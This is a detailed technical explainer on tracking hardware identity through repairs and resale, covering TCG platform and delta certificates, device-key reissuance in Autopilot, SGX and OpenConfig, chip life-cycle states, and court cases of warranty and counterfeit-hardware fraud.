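In Caliptra, changing the owner's firmware key and refreshing the LDevID are separate operations with different limits. The default fuse array allows 128 full ownerships. The random numbers used to derive the LDevID are stored in four fuse slots according to one passage of CHIPS Alliance's specification, and in two according to another. If each owner fills one slot, the second or fourth owner will fill the last one, depending on which passage is correct, although the chip can still change hands dozens of times.

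The keys that sign everyday attestations change with the owner. Caliptra derives them partly from the owner's firmware key and lists a hash of that key in the certificate, so C can check that an accelerator uses C's firmware key rather than B's. If the accelerator returns to A with the same firmware, settings and firmware key it had there before, and nobody has filled another slot, Caliptra derives A's old attestation keys again.

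Caliptra has no general service for revoking an LDevID certificate. CHIPS Alliance suggests that owners keep a list of the LDevIDs they accept, or revoke a certificate higher up the chain. Unlocking a chip doesn't remove its LDevID from the seller's list, so the seller has to do that separately.

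## Platform certificates and delta certificates

A server's TPM can prove its own identity, but not which accelerators, drives or network cards are in the same chassis. Manufacturers can list those parts in a platform certificate, a signed description of one machine that refers to its root of trust. Anyone who later replaces a part can sign a delta certificate, which lists only the change. A buyer who has both can work out which parts should be in the machine and compare them with the parts installed.

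The Trusted Computing Group published the current version of its platform certificate profile, version 2.1, on 27 January 2026. The group introduced delta certificates in version 1.1, *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020).

### What the certificate lists

Suppose firm A's server came with a platform certificate. In simplified form, it might contain:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Root of trust | Reference to the endorsement key certificate of the server's TPM |
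| Server | Maker, model, version and serial number |
| Accelerators | Serial numbers 101 to 108 |
| Signed by | The server's manufacturer |

Component entries can give each part's maker and model and, for a network card, its hardware address. The certificate also covers the "trusted building blocks", such as the first code to run at startup and the connection between that code's memory chip and the motherboard.

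Many certificates may be less detailed than this. Version 1.1 requires a certificate to state the server's maker, model and version and to reference its TPM, but the serial number and component list are optional. The Trusted Computing Group classed the component list as unrelated to security. A valid certificate might therefore omit the accelerators, so a buyer has to check which components it lists before relying on it.

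Two programs can describe the same part differently if one reads a table prepared by the machine's firmware and the other queries the part directly. Issuers therefore label entries with component class registry codes that indicate how they collected the information, so a verifier can collect it the same way on any operating system. The Trusted Computing Group lists four registries: a general one of its own, one for storage devices, one for PCIe (the connection that most accelerators use), and one for SMBIOS, the standard firmware table that describes a machine's hardware.

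The US National Security Agency (NSA) maintains free software for making platform certificates. NSA's *Full platform with traits* gives a sample certificate that describes a laptop by maker, model and serial number. The entry for the laptop's solid-state drive has codes for the maker and a model number, but no serial number. If the drive were replaced with another of the same model, the certificate would still match. The sample is only a tutorial, but a server certificate that listed accelerators this way couldn't reveal a swap between two of the same model.

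### Why the list is separate from the key

A platform certificate is usually an attribute certificate, which has no public key of its own, unlike an ordinary certificate. It refers to the TPM's endorsement key certificate and adds signed facts about the machine that contains the TPM.

The Trusted Computing Group recommends this form when the facts and the key have different lifecycles. The endorsement key in A's server should last as long as the TPM, whereas accelerator 5 failed after a year. If the endorsement key certificate contained the parts list, somebody would have to reissue it after every repair. The TPM's manufacturer usually signs that certificate and has probably never seen the server. Version 2.1 also allows a platform certificate to take the ordinary form, an option that version 1.1 had dropped as redundant.

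To use the platform certificate, firm C first checks that the TPM has the endorsement key, using the credential activation procedure described earlier. C then checks that the platform certificate refers to that key's certificate, and compares the listed parts with the machine. If somebody had moved the TPM into a different server, its platform certificate would still list the old server's serial number and parts, and the comparison would fail. Clearing the TPM before a sale does not affect these checks, but changing the endorsement seed breaks the link between the TPM and its platform certificate.

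The certificate also helps a firm set up machines it hasn't unpacked. A purchasing department usually knows the serial numbers of the servers it ordered, and the certificate shows which endorsement key belongs to each.

The manufacturer normally signs the first platform certificate because it assembled the machine, but version 2.1 allows any entity to issue one. Version 1.1 advises against signing unless the issuer is satisfied that the machine contains the TPM named in the certificate. A verifier can't tell from the signature how carefully the issuer checked.

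### Recording a replacement

When accelerator 5 fails, A's technician removes the part with serial number 105 and installs a replacement with serial number 377. A, or whoever did the repair, can then issue this delta certificate:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Base certificate | Reference to the server's platform certificate |
| Server | Same maker, model, version and serial number as before |
| Removed | Accelerator, serial number 105 |
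| Added | Accelerator, serial number 377 |
| Signed by | Firm A |

The other seven accelerators don't appear because a delta may list only components that were added, removed or modified. A modified entry would suit a part that stays in the machine but whose description changes, for instance after a firmware update.

If A later replaces a network card, the next delta refers to the first delta as its base, not to the original platform certificate. The certificates therefore form a chain that different firms can extend without asking the manufacturer to sign anything.

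Under the 2020 rules, the issuer must check that the delta certificate accurately describes the change and refers to the right base certificate. The delta must expire on the same date as its base, so a repairer can't use it to extend the validity of the manufacturer's original certificate. The manufacturer doesn't expect the original to expire during the machine's normal life anyway.

The rules also limit what a repairer may change before signing. The work must not invalidate the manufacturer's security claims about the startup hardware, or stop the machine from meeting the specification it was built to. The repairer must not alter or replace the TPM, or change its endorsement seed. A repairer may add further endorsement keys and mention their certificates in the delta, but the original ones must remain valid. These limits allow a new accelerator but not a new motherboard that carries a new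 TPM. In that case, the manufacturer may have to revoke the platform certificate.

The Trusted Computing Group reserves revocation of a delta certificate for cases where an attacker may have compromised the issuer's signing system or someone has revoked a certificate earlier in the chain, so an ordinary repair doesn't revoke anything. But if thieves steal a busy repairer's signing key, every server the repairer worked on may lose its delta certificate and any later ones that depend on it, even though all the parts are genuine.

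### Checking the resold server

C has bought the server from reseller B. Each delta refers to the certificate before it, so C can trace the chain from the newest delta back to the platform certificate. C then has to apply the changes in the opposite order, oldest first, because a later delta may remove a part that an earlier one added. A verifier could do it like this:

```
parts    = component list in the platform certificate
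previous = platform certificate

for each delta, oldest first:
    stop unless the signature is valid and C trusts the signer
    stop if the issuer has revoked the delta
    stop unless the delta refers to previous
    stop unless the server's details and the expiry date match previous
    remove, add and modify parts as the delta lists
    previous = this delta

stop unless parts = the parts found in the server
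```

Before the loop, C checks the platform certificate's signature and its reference to the TPM. The original list contains accelerators 101 to 108. A's delta removes 105 and adds 377, so C should find 101 to 104, 106 to 108, and 377.

The result depends on which documents C has and which part is in the machine. In the last two rows, B has taken out the real replacement and installed a smuggled accelerator with serial number 900:

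| Certificates C has | Eighth accelerator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Platform certificate and A's delta | 377 | Match |
| Platform certificate only | 377 | Mismatch |
| Platform certificate and A's delta | 900 | Mismatch |
| Platform certificate, A's delta and a delta from B | 900 | Match, if C trusts B |

If A's delta is missing, C learns that somebody has replaced an accelerator but cannot tell an honest, undocumented repair from a theft or a swap. C can ask A for the delta or repair records. If A never issued a delta and has since closed, a properly repaired server will keep failing the check until someone C trusts inspects it and signs a new platform certificate.

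A gap in the middle of the chain is worse. Suppose A's delta for the accelerator is lost, but C has a later delta for a network card from a repairer it trusts. C can't apply the later delta because its base is missing, though C can see from the delta's reference to that base which certificate to ask for.

Suppose an unfamiliar repairer, firm R, replaced accelerator 5 and signed the delta. C can confirm that the holder of R's key signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but C still has to decide whether to trust the serial numbers R recorded. If C rejects R's delta, every later delta in the chain fails, including any that the server's manufacturer signed. C also can't treat the manufacturer's later signature as approval of R's work, because the rules require each issuer to check only its own changes and its reference to the base.

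Someone could also leave out the newest certificates, since nothing in an older certificate shows that a newer one exists. A verifier can usually detect the omission because the hardware no longer matches the older certificates. But if the repair depot had fixed accelerator 105 and A had put it back in the same server, the original platform certificate would match again. C could then verify the server's current parts without learning about either repair.

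Delta certificates are therefore an incomplete custody record. They can show who recorded a change and which parts were involved, but B can buy and sell the server without issuing one. They also don't track a part after it leaves the server. When A removes accelerator 105, it drops off the server's list of parts, and a later buyer of that accelerator wouldn't normally receive the server's certificates.

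### The NIST demonstration

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a demonstration of this kind of checking in 2022, as Special Publication 1800-34. The project aimed to use hardware roots of trust when organisations buy computers and throughout their working lives. It covered how to create verifiable descriptions of machines and components, which NIST expected manufacturers, integrators and even IT departments to produce.

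The design combined equipment and verification software from several suppliers:

| Supplier | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Dell | A server and a laptop, with its Secured Component Verification tools |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | A server, with its Platform Certificate Verification Tool |
| Intel | HP and Lenovo laptops, with its Transparent Supply Chain tools |
| HP Inc. | Two laptops, with tools for protecting firmware and detecting tampering |
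| Seagate | Three hard drives and an enclosure, with interfaces for authenticating drives and attesting their firmware |
| Eclypsium | A device scanner and an analytics service |
| NSA | Its HIRS verification software |

IBM's QRadar, which monitors security events, and Archer's risk-management software were also part of the setup.

The project was a useful test bed for new computers from large manufacturers, but its equipment list includes no AI accelerators, and none of its suppliers was an independent repairer or reseller. It therefore can't show whether buyers would accept a delta certificate from a small repair shop, as a second-hand market would require.

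Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel each provided their own verification tools, which could be inconvenient for a firm with equipment from several manufacturers. In January 2026, the Trusted Computing Group published common requirements for the certificates and firmware manifests that suppliers of business PCs and servers should deliver. The manifests list the firmware measurements that a healthy machine should report. The requirements also cover changes made by resellers, so customers can check that approved customisations are authentic and traceable. They leave the verification software to others.

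### Tools and products in 2026

A repairer can issue a delta with *paccor*, a free NSA tool that collects hardware details and creates, signs and checks platform certificates. It can sign with a key stored in a file or on a separate security device, or through a remote signing service, so a small workshop and a large manufacturer could both use it.

The tool supports all three generations of the format, and NSA's *Profile Matrix* recommends version 2.1 for anything new:

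| Version | Form of certificate | Kinds of certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Attribute or ordinary | Base |
| 1.1 | Attribute only | Base, delta |
| 2.1 | Attribute or ordinary | Base, delta, rebase |

"Base" here means the original platform certificate. The name "rebase" suggests a new full list that replaces a long chain, which would help the owner of a server that has had many repairs or is missing a delta. But a buyer would then not normally see the earlier changes unless the owner kept the old chain.

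Software support for the new version is uneven. Paccor still produces version 1.1 certificates by default. In March 2026, the NSA's verifier, HIRS, handled version 1.1, but support for version 2.0 was still in development. A repairer who followed the NSA's advice and issued a version 2.1 delta could therefore have produced one that HIRS couldn't process. The NSA's *Which Spec Version?* also warns that some newer entries have no exact equivalent in the older formats, so converting a certificate can lose detail.

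The HIRS project page, *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*, describes HIRS as a prototype for testing and development, not production. Dell's *How to Validate Secured Component Verification (on Device) Certificates* nevertheless explains how customers can use it. The customer uploads the machine's platform certificate, along with the certificates for Dell's signing keys and the TPM manufacturer's root key, then turns on checks of the endorsement key certificate, the platform certificate and the components listed in it.

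Demand for platform certificates may grow. Dell's *How to Keep Device Trust Close to the Vest* says that US federal agencies will soon have to include them when they buy equipment. Dell sells such certificates, so its blog is weak evidence for the timing or scope of any such rule. A purchasing rule would encourage certificates for new machines more than the delta certificates that should follow. Repairers would still need a reason to issue those, such as a buyer who pays more for a server with a complete chain.

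### Serial numbers without proof

C compares signed serial numbers with the numbers the machine reports, which are usually unsigned. HIRS, for example, reads hardware details through a program installed on the machine. If B controlled the operating system, B could alter what that program reads, so that it reported accelerator 377 while accelerator 900 was in the slot.

C can prevent this by wiping the disks and starting the server from its own clean system. That removes B's software but doesn't help if the part itself reports a false serial number. A counterfeiter who can rewrite a part's memory can give it a serial number copied from a genuine platform certificate, which lists them for the whole machine.

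Modern accelerators allow a better check, because C can test each one's device key and read the serial number from its device certificate. B can't pass accelerator 900 off as 377, because its key matches only its own certificate. The software has to compare the same kind of number from both certificates, since a platform certificate might list the serial number printed on the board, while the device certificate identifies the individual GPU.

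Since version 1.1, the platform certificate format has allowed a component's entry to refer to the component's own platform certificate, forming a tree. Version 2.1 works with roots of trust other than TPMs, so an accelerator's platform certificate could refer to the accelerator's root of trust. C could then follow the server's certificate to evidence that can be tested with a signature. This would require accelerator makers to issue such certificates and verifiers to check them. For fans, cables and other parts with no key, C would still depend on the reported number or a physical inspection.

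### Whose deltas to accept

Signed proof of serial numbers doesn't solve the problem in the last row of the earlier table. B can install the smuggled accelerator and sign a delta that removes 377 and adds 900. Every entry in that delta is true, but the delta doesn't show how B got the accelerator.

The format does not prevent B from doing this. Version 1.1 refers to "any authorized entity" that modifies a machine, but technically B needs only a signing key and a tool such as paccor. The Trusted Computing Group lets the verifier decide which issuers to trust, under a policy that the organisation relying on the result can supply.

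B's signature still has some value because it gives C a document linking B's key to serial number 900. Without a delta certificate, B could tell C over the phone that the unexpected accelerator came from an RMA exchange, but C would not have that document. If the manufacturer later reports that it shipped 900 to a different customer, C can use the certificate to show investigators who recorded the change, as long as C knows the key belongs to B.

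C has to choose a policy before that happens. If C accepts deltas only from the server's manufacturer, B's trick fails, but C also has to reject every server that an independent workshop has repaired without the manufacturer's involvement. If C accepts deltas from anyone, the chain becomes a list of unverified claims. C could keep a list of approved repairers, but would have to identify each one, obtain its signing certificate, and find out whether it checks where its parts come from. That might be reasonable for one expensive server, but a broker who buys thousands of used machines may encounter dozens of repairers, some of them no longer in business.

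C could also vary the policy by part. A delta from an unknown repairer might be good enough for a network card, while a new accelerator would need a signature from an approved firm or a match in the manufacturer's shipping records.

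## Reissuing an identity when the part holding the key is replaced

Delta certificates work only while a server keeps the TPM that its platform certificate refers to. If the motherboard holding the TPM fails and is replaced, firm A's server will have a different endorsement key, and any system that recognises machines by their keys will treat it as a new server.

Accelerators and switches can have the same problem. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have their root of trust on the die, so a repairer can replace a faulty power component on the board without changing the device key, but replacing the GPU changes it. Other designs put the root of trust on a separate chip, and replacing that chip changes the identity even if the processor it protects still works. NVIDIA says its switch trays contain both kinds of root of trust.

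### Why nobody should copy the old key

Copying the old key into the new part would save A from enrolling the server again. But a dead chip can't export its key, and a working chip normally blocks export. A manufacturer could keep a copy of every key it installs, but anyone who stole the copies could clone all the devices.

Copying the key to a replacement chip leaves two chips with the same key, even when the repair is honest. Depots repair and resell returned boards, so the failed part may later work in another machine. Two machines would then pass every signature test as A's server, and a checker couldn't tell them apart.

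The new part should therefore have its own key and certificate. Someone then has to sign a statement that links its identity to the old part's, or the server's verifiable history ends with the old motherboard.

### What the signed link should contain

To be useful to a later buyer, the link would need:

- hashes of the old and new certificates, so that nobody can substitute another part's certificate;
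- the machine's serial number, and a list of the parts that stayed in it;
- the date, the fault and the name of the firm that did the work;
- what happened to the old part, such as an RMA number or a record of its destruction;
- a signature made with the new part's key, to show that the part really has that key.

Each old identity should also have only one successor. Otherwise reseller B could use the clean history of one dead accelerator to pass off three smuggled ones as legitimate. Preventing this, like preventing a voucher from being sold twice, requires a shared register that would reject a second link from the same old part. The link doesn't disable the old key, and revoking the old certificate is a separate enforcement problem.

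If A replaces a part that still works, the old part can sign the link itself. If the part is dead, somebody else has to sign:

| Signer | What the signer can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same machine | The old part has gone and a new one is in its place | Has no information about where the old part went |
| Owner | The old part was in this machine, and the owner ordered the repair | May be about to sell the machine and want it to look clean |
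| Repairer | Which part came out and which went in | May be unknown to the buyer |
| Manufacturer | Which part came back and which one it shipped | Sees only the repairs that go through it |

For an RMA exchange, the manufacturer is probably the best signer, because it receives the dead part and supplies the new one. After an independent repair, a buyer might reasonably ask for both the owner's signature and the repairer's. While it still works, A could also sign a statement naming a recovery key that can be used to appoint A's successor if A fails. But anyone who stole the recovery key could attach the server's history to other hardware.

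Microsoft, Intel and OpenConfig each run or specify a system that deals with some of this.

### Replacing a motherboard in Windows Autopilot

Windows Autopilot is Microsoft's service for setting up company computers. A firm or its dealer registers each computer in advance. When an employee first switches it on, Windows contacts the service, looks up which firm the computer belongs to and downloads that firm's settings.

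Windows Autopilot takes as input a "hardware hash", a description of the computer. Microsoft's *Windows Autopilot FAQ* lists its contents, which include an identifier from the firmware, network addresses, the disk's serial number and the TPM's public endorsement key. A computer with a new network card can probably keep using its old hash, so the service must tolerate small differences, but a computer with a new TPM or motherboard counts as "a new device".

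Microsoft considers motherboard replacement outside Autopilot's scope but gives a procedure for using the computer with Autopilot again. A's administrator removes the old registration, has the board replaced, generates a new hash and registers it. The service checks whether another organisation has registered the same hardware and, if none has, creates a new registration in A's name. The procedure creates no signed link to the old registration, so only A's own records show that this is the same laptop with a new board.

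If an administrator forgets the first step, the Windows Autopilot service stops trusting the old record once it detects the new board, and marks the computer "Fix pending" or "Attention required", according to Microsoft's *Return of key functionality for Windows Autopilot sign-in and deployment experience* (2022). Microsoft announced in the same post that some repaired computers would re-enroll automatically. However, Dell's *Replacement Hardware Bound to Windows Autopilot*, a support page revised in April 2026, reports that Microsoft ran into problems with the process and that automatic re-enrollment no longer works after a board swap.

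The usual failure comes from a previous owner's registration. Manufacturers often repair computers with refurbished boards. If the board's previous owner never deregistered it, the repaired laptop shows its user another company's sign-in page, and A's attempt to register it fails with error 808. Dell's *Solving the Autopilot Motherboard Repair Challenge* attributes this to a misunderstanding. Microsoft expected customers to deregister a computer when its board was replaced, but customers didn't think of it as a new computer because the manufacturer's serial number hadn't changed. Refurbishing the board didn't remove the registration, because it is stored in Microsoft's cloud.

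The victim had to prove ownership to Microsoft, which could take several days. Dell now routinely deregisters the boards it removes, and its support staff can deregister others after checking the computer's service tag. This works only for boards fitted at the factory. If a board was installed during a repair and the customer registered it with a new hash, only that customer or Microsoft can deregister it. A board on its second refurbishment may therefore be more likely to cause trouble than one on its first.

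Some boards still arrive with old registrations. An administrator asked for a less painful solution to this problem in a question-and-answer session hosted by Microsoft. The reply was that manufacturers "are told to clear" the data, and that administrators could test a repaired computer on a network before giving it to its user.

The reply also recommended a newer feature, Device Association, which Paoli (2026), in *Windows 11 26H2 Hits Release Preview*, says requires a physical computer with a TPM 2.0. Patch My PC's *Windows Autopilot Device Association* traced how it works. An administrator exports the computer's identity data and imports it into Microsoft's management service. The computer then uses its TPM to prove that it has the matching private key, and Microsoft returns a signed statement of which organisation the computer belongs to. Windows stores this statement in the firmware's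 memory, where it survives a reinstallation.

Somebody who copies the exported file can't use the key. But the TPM and the firmware's memory are normally both on the motherboard, so A would presumably have to associate the computer again after a board swap. A refurbished board could also carry its previous owner's association. Patch My PC found that Windows skips the export step if an association is already stored, so refurbishers may have to clear the board's memory as well as the cloud record.

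### Adding a processor to an Intel SGX server

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) run programs in protected areas of memory that the operating system can't read. A customer can use remote attestation to check that such a program is running on genuine Intel hardware. In a server with several processors, the processors have to attest as one platform, so they share platform keys.

The processors create these keys after the server is assembled, so the factory can't certify them in advance. When the server first starts, its BIOS (startup firmware) produces a platform manifest for Intel's registration service. Intel checks every processor in the manifest against a database of hardware key certificates to confirm that each is genuine and in good standing. If they all pass, Intel issues certificates that let the server attest as a single platform.

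When a technician replaces a failed processor in a two-processor server, the server doesn't necessarily need a new identity, because the surviving processor still belongs to the registered platform. Intel describes a separate procedure in which the BIOS produces an add-processor request rather than a new manifest. The registration service then issues a platform membership certificate. According to enclaive's *Platform Registration*, a glossary from a confidential-computing company, the service has a dedicated key for signing these authorisations.

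Of the three systems, Intel's comes closest to a signed link. Its certificate connects a new part to an existing platform, and the signer can check that the part is genuine. But the certificate covers only the processor that was added, so A would still need its own record of why the old one was removed and where it went.

Each processor has its own hardware key, derived from its fuses, which stays in that processor. The platform keys identify the group, and a new processor can't take part without them, so sharing them is less of an exception to the rule against copying than it may seem. The old processor remains a risk after it is removed. enclaive notes that the hardware key also produces the keys that seal stored secrets, so somebody with the old processor and a copy of its sealed data could presumably recover the platform keys.

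Under Intel's *SGX Registration Server Request*, the BIOS should expose the manifest only until software reports that registration is complete, because the manifest contains privacy-sensitive information. This precaution can cause a failure later, when the manifest is no longer available. In *Can not get platform manifest on multi-package platform*, a post on Intel's forum, Laisky reported a multi-processor machine that produced neither a manifest nor an attestation. The post doesn't establish the cause, but a second-hand buyer could find the manifest missing because the seller had finished registering the server.

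That buyer could try to use the existing registration or have the BIOS set up new platform keys and register those. New keys would separate the server from its previous owner's platform identity, but Intel could still recognize the server because the processors' hardware keys stay the same.

### Swapping a control card under OpenConfig

Large network switches often have two control cards, each with its own processor and TPM, so that one can take over if the other fails. OpenConfig, a group of network operators, has designed an enrollment system that treats each card as a separate device. The system, described in *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners*, starts from two keys that the switch's manufacturer has certified on each card, one to identify the card and one to sign attestations.

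The owner's enrollment service takes the two certificates and checks that both lead back to the manufacturer, contain the same card serial number, and match the details of the card it expected. It then issues a pair of certificates for the same two keys, signed by the owner. The owner can decide when the new certificates expire and revoke them itself, and it doesn't depend on the manufacturer's certificate service every time a switch attests.

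A technician can replace a failed card while the other one carries traffic:

1. The working card sends the new card a random number.
2. The new card signs it with its factory identity key and returns the signature with its certificate.
3. The working card checks both and tells A's systems that a new card has arrived.
4. A enrolls the new card and attests its firmware.
5. If the card passes, A gives it a certificate for its everyday connections. The card generates the private key for this certificate itself.

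The two cards never share private keys for these connections, even though they are in the same chassis, so a failed card returned to the manufacturer doesn't contain the surviving card's key.

OpenConfig's test plan *enrollz_and_attestz* specifies which failures the system should produce. A new card that hasn't enrolled must fail attestation, and a card must reject owner certificates that belong to another card's keys. A full factory reset deletes the owner's certificates but keeps the manufacturer's, so attestation fails until the card enrolls again. A test plan can't show how often operators run into these failures.

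Missing records may be the more common problem. OpenConfig has a second method for cards without manufacturer-certified identity keys. The owner looks up the card's endorsement key by serial number in a database supplied by the manufacturer, then sends a challenge that only the card's TPM can answer. If the owner bought a spare card from a broker and the manufacturer hasn't included that card in the owner's database, the lookup will find nothing.

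The working card is well placed to report the swap because it was there before and after. But OpenConfig has it report only the new card's arrival, and doesn't define a signed statement naming both cards. A could create one from that report and its own repair records. Manufacturers have begun to support the system, and Mahabaleshwar (2026) documents it for Arista's switches.

### Certificate slots

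OpenConfig's owner certificates exist alongside the manufacturer's. Many server parts support a similar arrangement through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF. A server's management controller uses SPDM to request a part's certificates, test its key and collect its firmware measurements.

An SPDM part can have up to eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, each holding one certificate chain. The manufacturer's chain normally goes in slot 0, as on the BlueField-3 network processor, and owners or tenants can use the others. The controller specifies a slot when it challenges the part, so A's systems can check A's chain, and a repair depot unfamiliar with A can check the manufacturer's.

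When a replacement accelerator arrives, A can get a certificate request from it, sign a certificate and write the new chain into slot 1. When A sells the accelerator to B, B can overwrite slot 1 and leave slot 0 unchanged. As with an LDevID that reuses the device key, overwriting the slot doesn't cancel other copies of A's certificate.

Version 1.2 of SPDM introduced the commands for requesting and installing certificates. NVIDIA's switch trays use version 1.1 to report their measurements, so an owner would need another tool to fill a certificate slot on such a part.

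A could also store the signed link in a certificate slot by including a hash of the failed accelerator's certificate in the certificate it issues to the replacement. The link would then travel with the hardware, but B would erase it by installing its own certificate in that slot, so someone would need to keep a copy elsewhere. A buyer can identify a refurbished part's previous owner from an old certificate chain left in it, but an empty slot doesn't show whether the part had one.

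None of this helps an independent repairer who needs a new certificate from the manufacturer. On NVIDIA's switch trays, the TPM's attestation key has a certificate from the facility that provisioned it, and that certificate chains to NVIDIA's root. A workshop that fits a new TPM can't sign such a certificate. Either NVIDIA would have to offer a provisioning service, or the customer would have to rely on the TPM's endorsement certificate and the workshop's signed link.

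### Chips opened for failure analysis

To find out why a chip failed, engineers may need its test and debug ports, which could expose the owner's secrets. Chip designers handle this with life-cycle states, which the chip records in one-time memory. In OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, a chip in normal use is in the production state, with its debug ports closed. To open it for analysis, the chip maker has to move it to the RMA state:

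1. The chip maker supplies an unlock token that works only on that chip.
2. The hardware erases all the owner's code and data from flash memory and confirms that they have gone.
3. The chip records the RMA state permanently and opens its test and debug ports.
4. The chip includes its new state in the calculation that produces its keys, so it now produces different ones.

Erasing the flash removes the owner's files, and changing the keys protects anything the owner encrypted with the old keys and stored elsewhere. Changing the keys also prevents the chip maker from impersonating a customer after using its token to open that customer's chip.

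A chip in the RMA state can't return to the production state. It still runs software, so a dishonest refurbisher could fit it to a board and sell it, but it can no longer produce the key in its factory certificate, and a buyer who tests that key will find out. An honest depot therefore has to choose before it puts a chip in the RMA state. It can look for the fault elsewhere on the board and keep the chip's identity, or it can analyse the chip, discard it, fit another and sign a statement linking the old identity to the new one.

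Some chips can't be analysed this way. The hardware must confirm the erasure before the chip can enter the RMA state, so a chip with faulty flash may never enter it. OpenTitan also has a variant of the production state that permanently rules out RMA. That would suit a customer who doesn't want even the chip maker to open a returned chip and accepts never learning why it failed.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists similar states but adds a debug-unlock state for production chips that gives almost as much access as RMA. This might let a depot examine a chip and still return it to service. OpenTitan rejects the idea because somebody with debug access could take over the device without the processor detecting it. Anyone who bought a chip unlocked this way would have to trust the depot's account of what it did.

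The last state is scrap, which disables everything except a port that reports the chip's state. Scrapping a chip doesn't require the owner's consent. A repairer could read that port and include the result in the signed link, as evidence that the old part won't reappear in another machine. The scrapped chip can't sign the reading, so the evidence would still depend on the repairer's honesty.

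## How returns and refurbishing have been used to disguise hardware

Warranty desks, repair depots and inspectors often have to judge whether a device is genuine from its serial number alone. In several US cases, criminals have exploited this by copying numbers, moving stickers or lying on forms. As far as the public accounts show, none of them extracted or forged a device key.

### Fake phones exchanged for real ones

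Between May 2017 and September 2019, Haotian Sun, Pengfei Xue and others submitted more than 6,000 counterfeit iPhones for repair so that Apple would replace them with genuine ones. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Foreign Nationals Sentenced for Multimillion-Dollar Scheme to Defraud Apple Inc*, the group received the fakes from Hong Kong at mailboxes around Washington, D.C., and took them to Apple stores and authorised repairers with false serial numbers or IMEI numbers (which identify phones to mobile networks). Apple lost more than $2.5 million.

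In February 2024, a jury convicted both men of mail fraud and conspiracy to commit mail fraud. The court sentenced Sun to 57 months in prison and ordered him to repay Apple about $1.07 million. Xue received 54 months and was ordered to repay about $398,000. Some accounts give different totals because the Department of Justice's *Two Foreign Nationals Convicted of Multimillion-Dollar Scheme to Defraud Apple Inc*, issued on the day of the verdict, cited more than 5,000 phones and an intended loss of more than $3 million.

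The fraud worked because a fake phone that won't start looks much like a genuine one with the same fault. MacTrast reported that the copied serial numbers belonged to real phones under Apple's warranty plan, and that technicians replaced the fakes when they couldn't get them to power on. A key in the chip wouldn't have exposed these fakes, because a dead phone can't answer a challenge, even if it is genuine. Apple could have refused to replace any phone that failed to answer, but that would have turned away honest customers with dead phones.

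Opening the phone and examining its parts before Apple handed over a new one would have helped. That may be too slow for a shop counter, but it is more reasonable for an accelerator, which costs far more and usually goes back to a depot anyway.

### Warranty claims on other people's hardware

The Department of Justice announced an indictment alleging that Justin David May obtained the serial numbers of valuable equipment, registered false domain names and email addresses, and told Cisco and Microsoft that hardware he had never owned had stopped working.

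May pleaded guilty to 42 counts of mail fraud, along with money laundering, tax evasion and moving fraudulently obtained goods between states. Slashdot's *Tech Scammer Who Fooled Cisco, Microsoft and Lenovo Out of Millions Jailed*, which quotes an article in The Register, reports that Cisco lost nearly $3.5 million of hardware in 12 months. Microsoft lost 137 laptops worth $364,761 at retail, and Lenovo lost hard drives worth $143,000. May sold the replacements on eBay and to computer parts dealers, according to Windows Central's *A scammer swindled $365,000 worth of goods out of Microsoft*.

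The length of his sentence is unclear. The Register reported seven years and eight months, and Windows Central almost eight years, but a release on the IRS website about Vaughn Simon, the second person sentenced in the same investigation, gives the earlier sentence as four years and eight months. The Department of Justice had charged Simon with making similar claims using serial numbers from Cisco, iRobot (which makes robot vacuums) and other companies.

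The manufacturers must have sent May replacements without first examining any failed hardware, since he had none to send. He corrupted the outside record by adding a false failure to the history of a device that belonged to someone else. If a manufacturer then marked that device as returned, it might later refuse to service it for the real owner. A false claim for an accelerator could also get around export controls, depending on how the rules treat replacements.

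A device key can't settle such a claim if the claimant says the device is dead. But the owner of a dead device can still sign with an owner key, because the private half is kept outside the device. If Cisco had known which owner key each machine accepted, it could have sent the claimant a random number to sign, and May would have been unable to sign it. Customers who had lost their key or never registered one would have had to return the faulty part before getting a new one.

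### Old equipment sold as new

Onur Aksoy, a Florida resident, sold old network equipment relabelled as new Cisco products. In June 2023 he pleaded guilty to two counts of an indictment for conspiring to traffic in counterfeit goods and to commit mail and wire fraud. In May 2024 a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking* (2024) reports that his plea agreement required him to pay Cisco $100 million and let the authorities destroy millions of dollars' worth of seized goods. Some of the equipment reached US military bases, according to *Counterfeit Cisco gear ended up in US military bases*, an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024).

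A device key would have been more useful here than in the warranty frauds, at least for equipment that powered on. A buyer could compare the model and serial number in the device certificate with the label on the case. An old switch disguised as a newer model would show a mismatch. If the switch was too old to have a device key, the missing key would be suspicious because the newer model should have one.

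Comparing the certificate with the label doesn't detect the fraud if the seller leaves the model and serial number unchanged and lies only about the age. A used switch sold as new still has a certificate that matches its label, because certificates don't record use. To check the age, the buyer would need the manufacturer's shipping record or something like the BRSKI log.

### Graphics cards without processors

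The evidence on stripped graphics cards comes from buyers, repairers and the technology press, not from courts. Most reports concern NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card that people also use for AI work. TechRadar's *Broken and GPU-less RTX 4090s are being sold secondhand by scammers* describes people who buy cards sold for parts, at around $200 each, and resell them as working. One customer received a genuine cooler attached to a board with no processor or memory.

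Other sellers have replaced the processor with a fake or an older model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, a Chinese shop owner came across a card whose processor was a piece of plastic marked with a production date in 2030. An earlier article from the same site mentions cards with older NVIDIA processors engraved to look like the 4090's.

PC Gamer's *Reports of RTX 4090s being sold in China without GPUs* suggests that the missing processors went into AI equipment, which was in demand after the US banned sales of the card to China. The timing and prices make this plausible, but the article doesn't trace any particular processor to a server.

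A graphics card stripped of its processor still has a genuine board and serial number, so it can fool even someone who knows the card well. According to a Reddit post covered by Zuhair in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090 Gets Returned To a Seller*, one owner sold a working 4090 and got back a card without its processor and memory. Checking the serial number might not have helped the seller, since the returned board could have been the one originally sold.

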